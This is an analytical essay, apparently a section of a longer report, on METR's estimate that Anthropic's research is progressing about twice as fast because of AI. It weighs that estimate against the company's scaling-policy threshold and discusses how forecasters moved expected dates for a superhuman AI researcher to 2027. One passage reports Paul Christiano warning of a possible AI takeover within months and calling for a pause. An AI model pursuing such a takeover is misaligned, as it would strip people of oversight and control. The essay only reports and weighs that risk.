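The difference between 1.9x and 2x matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do and includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than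 to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The threshold therefore covers the danger that METR raised in May, of a large acceleration before AI replaces researchers.

Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up research approached the twofold threshold during 2026. In April, it put the effect well short of a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described research as significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and the Haiku 5.5 card later gave 1.7x. These figures aren't directly comparable, because some compare research with and without AI while others compare the rate of progress before and after a date.

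The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

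METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the investigation, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. The central estimates of 1.9x and about 2x are too close to the threshold to show whether Anthropic has met it, and the confidence interval extends well to either side. The policy and METR also use different baselines. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR used the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's models improved faster at some earlier time, the ratio under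 the policy would be lower.

The answer also depends on what the policy says about causes. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9x acceleration, AI alone would have raised the overall rate to about 1.7x, which falls short if the policy requires AI to double the pace by itself. As Cotra describes the policy, AI only has to be a plausible explanation for the doubling. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

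## Forecasts checked against events

If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, then AI 2027 was slightly too slow, and the more careful model that replaced it was much too slow. Forecasters reacted to the estimate within days, and some brought their dates forward by years.

### The 2025 survey

In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast as in 2018–2024 for at least one two-year period before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. Five of the eight specialists had a relevant degree or had done research in machine learning.

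METR also asked how the answers would change if AI reached certain skill levels. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the specialists' only to 20.5%. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027. The specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Individual answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude and the panels were small, so the medians could easily have been different.

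The survey's event may be closer than either group thought. The best ECI scores have risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace and implies that the earlier pace was about 8 points a year. At Anthropic, the yearly gain on the company's own index rose from about 15 points to about 29 in October 2025, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). If the two indexes are comparable, and if 8 points a year was typical of 2018–2024, Anthropic's progress is already about 3.6 times as fast as in the survey's base period. Anthropic would have to keep up this pace until autumn 2027 for it to last two full years.

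But much of that increase came in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models and AI was still little help to researchers. METR asked about the pace of progress, whatever its cause, so the answer could turn out to be yes even if AI research contributed only moderately.

The follow-up questions also didn't cover how the acceleration would come about, because they were about what would happen once AI matched or replaced researchers. Staff at Anthropic told METR that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting them, and agents still do badly on open-ended projects.

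Other forecasts from the same period were also too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months was a good guess. Todd's own forecast, from March 2025, also underestimated progress.

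### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario. They scored each numerical prediction for pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. In February 2026 the overall score was about 65%, and different ways of averaging across categories gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these figures a worse guide. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

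AI 2027, published in April 2025, placed its takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, over the course of 2027. The start of that year was 21 months away and the end was 33 months away. At 65% of the forecast pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a somewhat later takeoff than this because they thought growth in compute and staff would slow down. In April the AI Futures Project used the 65% figure to put an Automated Coder in 2028.

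By August the project had raised its estimate to 70–90%, depending on which predictions it counted and how it averaged them. It had dropped some older predictions, such as the benchmark scores for mid-2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

In the February grading, AI's speed-up of research had reached only about 17% of what the scenario predicted, far below the overall average of 65%. The leading company's revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. The speed-up, on which the scenario's takeoff depends, therefore contributed little to the overall average.

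One reason for the low score is that, after publishing AI 2027, the forecasters concluded that AI had been helping less at the start of the scenario than they had assumed. As an invented example, say a scenario has the multiplier rising from 1.1x to 1.5x in a year, but it actually rises by 0.15. If it began at 1.1x, it ends at 1.25x and has covered 38% of the predicted rise. If it began at 1.05x, the same growth takes it to 1.2x, which is only 25% of the way from 1.1x to 1.5x. If it rises from 1.05x to 1.1x, the score is zero, even though AI's contribution has doubled.

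The project accepted that this makes "pace" an awkward description of the multiplier's score, but reasonably kept the result because real progress was still behind the scenario. A bigger problem is that nobody had measured the multiplier in 2026 either. The forecasters had outside figures for revenue and benchmark scores, but for the multiplier they were comparing an old guess with a new guess of their own.

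Naam, a critic of AI 2027, calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100, using the 80% success rates at OpenAI and Google. The scenario's forecast was for tasks like those in METR's test suite, and Naam notes that AI 2027 had warned of a gap between those and real work. The comparison is a good reason not to treat the benchmark forecast as a forecast of what AI can do inside a company, but it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong about tasks like METR's.

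### The revision of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 1.7x that METR's figures imply for AI's part of the acceleration.

This figure is for the overall rate of progress. By Greenblatt's formula, making staff 1.7x as productive raises the overall rate to only about 1.2x, and reaching an overall rate of 1.7x requires making them 3.7x as productive.

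In the AI 2027 scenario, AI speeds up progress this much about five months later, in spring 2027. The project's forecasters therefore put the multiplier ahead of schedule, three months after describing it as lagging behind the scenario's other predictions. AI systems did improve in those months, but much of the change probably came from the forecasters replacing their own estimate of the multiplier with one based on METR's. The change shows how little anyone outside the companies had known about the multiplier's value.

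The August version of the AI Futures Model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which produced the fastest progress of any forecaster's.

The forecasters moved their dates much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. Lifland's median for a SAR was about 2030 and is now 2027, according to a statement that thezvi quotes. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks a SAR will probably arrive during 2027, as long as companies and governments don't deliberately slow development by much. Their estimates of the chance that an AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

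### How 1.7x becomes a date

Part of the revision doesn't depend on a feedback loop. A milestone 30 index points away takes two years to reach at 15 points a year, but only about one at a steady 29.

One of the update's methods applies this reasoning to research taste, the ability that the AI Futures Model treats as the main obstacle after coding. Extending its growth in a straight line at the recent pace gives a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation handles uncertainty about the parameters. Lifland and colleagues also tried several other extrapolations:

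| Method | Forecast for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software progress can feed an explosion by itself | During 2027 |
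| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 |

The last method uses the new multiplier most directly. The model normally runs many simulations, each with different parameters drawn from the forecasters' ranges. Lifland and colleagues left those ranges unchanged but kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. Half of those runs reached a SAR by February 2027.

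That date is so early because, in the median surviving run, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. The surviving runs also let AI speed up its own development, which the straight-line method leaves out. But these runs were at the edge of the model's original range and made up under 4% of it with Kokotajlo's parameters. Because the model gave such a low probability to what has happened so far, it may not be a good guide to what happens next.

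The forecast also depends on when the speed-up began. When Lifland and colleagues added the requirement that AI's effect on the overall rate was 1.2x in May, the forecast dates moved later, because most runs that reached 1.7x in November had grown even faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x over that period.

Rough projections from these figures depend heavily on the May value. If the multiplier rose from 1.2x in May to 1.7x six months later, AI's contribution (the part above 1) grew 3.5-fold. At that rate, progress would be almost 10 times as fast as its old pace by November 2027. If the May value was really 1.4x, the same calculation gives about 3x. Outsiders can't rule out either value, and METR thinks causes other than AI were important when the acceleration began.

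The method based on ECI points has the same sensitivity. It gives December 2027 if the uplift that staff reported over the past year is accurate, but July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. A lower estimate of past uplift gives an earlier date because it implies that AI's help grew faster to reach its present level.

The methods agree fairly well but are not independent. Most extrapolate data from Anthropic, and several rely on the same acceleration in its benchmark scores. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly because they thought it was urgent. They say it may contain modeling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. They could not determine why the August model had been wrong.

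### How other forecasters responded

According to thezvi in *AI #196*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. Thezvi reports that Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

The same writer agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The writer would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. The writer also criticizes the forecasters who moved furthest, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a large speed-up for months, so anyone who took them seriously should have revised sooner. This criticism has some merit, but it was sensible to give METR's judgment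 more weight than Anthropic's own claims, because METR's investigators had seen internal records and Anthropic's staff had an interest in the company's success.

Greenblatt's expectation for 2026, a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x, now looks too low if 1.7x is right, though he had already been moving toward higher estimates. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he explained why he thought Anthropic's forecast was unlikely to come true. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that he had expected AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's test suite. It was about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

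Given that pattern, AI could plausibly have sped up benchmark scores a lot and research as a whole by less. Greenblatt's range also remains possible. If the overall acceleration is 1.3x, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, AI's part is about 1.24x. If it is 1.4x, the result of METR's calculation with other developers' models, AI's part is about 1.3x.

### The case against the inference

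The most detailed objection is in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli had first published an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, then became less comfortable with it.

One argument is that METR's public report rules out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli expects that experiment compute did grow faster than before. When AI makes researchers more productive, each can use more experiments, so a sensible company would give them more compute.

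By Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to the old trend would make overall progress 1.24x as fast, even if AI's help didn't change. That extra 0.24 is more than the 0.18 that METR's guess leaves for all non-AI causes together (20% of the extra 0.9). The added compute would also reduce the labour uplift needed to explain an overall rate of 1.9x, from about 4.7x to 2.7x.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether experiment compute doubled relative to its trend. METR's full report may address this, since the investigators had compute figures for many areas. The objection is still a good one, and it matters for the forecast even if AI's usefulness led the company to buy the extra chips, because AI labour can grow as fast as models improve, whereas a company has to buy and install compute. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have also found that faster growth in spending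 and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam, although their analysis does not establish AI's share.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff surveys. The same model implies that if AI made each researcher 7x as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing frontier AI. Probably few of its researchers would agree. Tadepalli calculates a labour uplift of only about 1.3x and an overall rate of 1.10x to 1.12x from OpenAI's survey of what its researchers would give up to keep their agents.

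This makes the highest self-reports hard to believe, but 1.3x is too low an estimate of AI's whole effect. According to Tadepalli, the survey's baseline was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5x as fast, the total speedup would be almost 2x. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be a little higher than the survey's.

Google DeepMind's progress is a third reason for doubt. Its recent Gemini models have scored very well on benchmarks, although its own figures for research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research decided which company was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a company can also catch up by copying known methods or spending more, and public models are weak evidence of what each company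 uses internally.

Finally, Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI could automate AI research, but argue that progress in other fields would still depend on slow work such as collecting data. METR's findings give them no reason to change their view of other fields, so the forecast of a SAR in 2027 has better support than the forecast of AI that can do everything else.

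### Does one estimate justify so large a revision?

A SAR would first appear at a single company, so evidence from one company can be enough to change the forecast, provided the company is a leading one and its pace reflects progress at the frontier. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with others, and a company that is catching up can temporarily improve faster than the frontier.

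The filtered model also treats AI's 1.7x as a fact, although METR calls AI's share a guess. How much a forecaster should change their probability depends on how likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion if that conclusion were false. Suppose METR would publish an estimate like this 70% of the time if AI really had sped up progress by 1.7x, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who gave the speedup a 4% chance beforehand should then raise that to about 23%, and someone who started at 20% should raise it to about 64%.

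A revision this large is hard to defend unless one already suspected that the August model was too slow. Lifland and colleagues had reasons to suspect this, including the faster improvement in coding agents that had already led them to shorten their forecasts in April. They also looked at other evidence, and most of their methods give later dates than the filtered model. A substantial move towards earlier dates was justified, but the public evidence for the 1.7x figure is too weak to support a confident forecast for 2027.

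### What a correct multiplier would prove

If METR's estimate holds up, AI 2027 forecast the multiplier more accurately than the December 2025 model that replaced it. The newer model corrected real errors in the old one, but it also assumed smaller speed-ups before coding is automated.

This can happen because different formulas can fit a single observed value. METR's findings suggest a progress multiplier of about 2.1x at Anthropic. With the endpoints from the earlier example (1.1x at the start and 8.5x for a Superhuman Coder), the April 2025 formula as coded would reach 2.1x after 32% of the work, and the corrected formula would reach it after 56%. Someone who observed 2.1x and used the faulty formula would conclude that about two-thirds of the work remained, while under the corrected formula less than half would remain.

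AI 2027 deserves some credit for predicting publicly that AI would soon accelerate research substantially, when many forecasters expected less. That is a reason to take its judgments seriously, but it is much weaker support for its method of estimating 5x for a Superhuman Coder, which was to multiply guessed gains together. To test those guesses, a company would have to measure each gain separately. METR's estimate is for an earlier stage, when people still do much of the work, and has no bearing on the later multipliers of 25x, 250x and 2,000x.

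The new forecasts will be easier to test because their dates are close. If no company has anything near a SAR by the end of 2027, most of the update's extrapolations will have failed, but METR could still have been right about how much AI was helping in October 2026.
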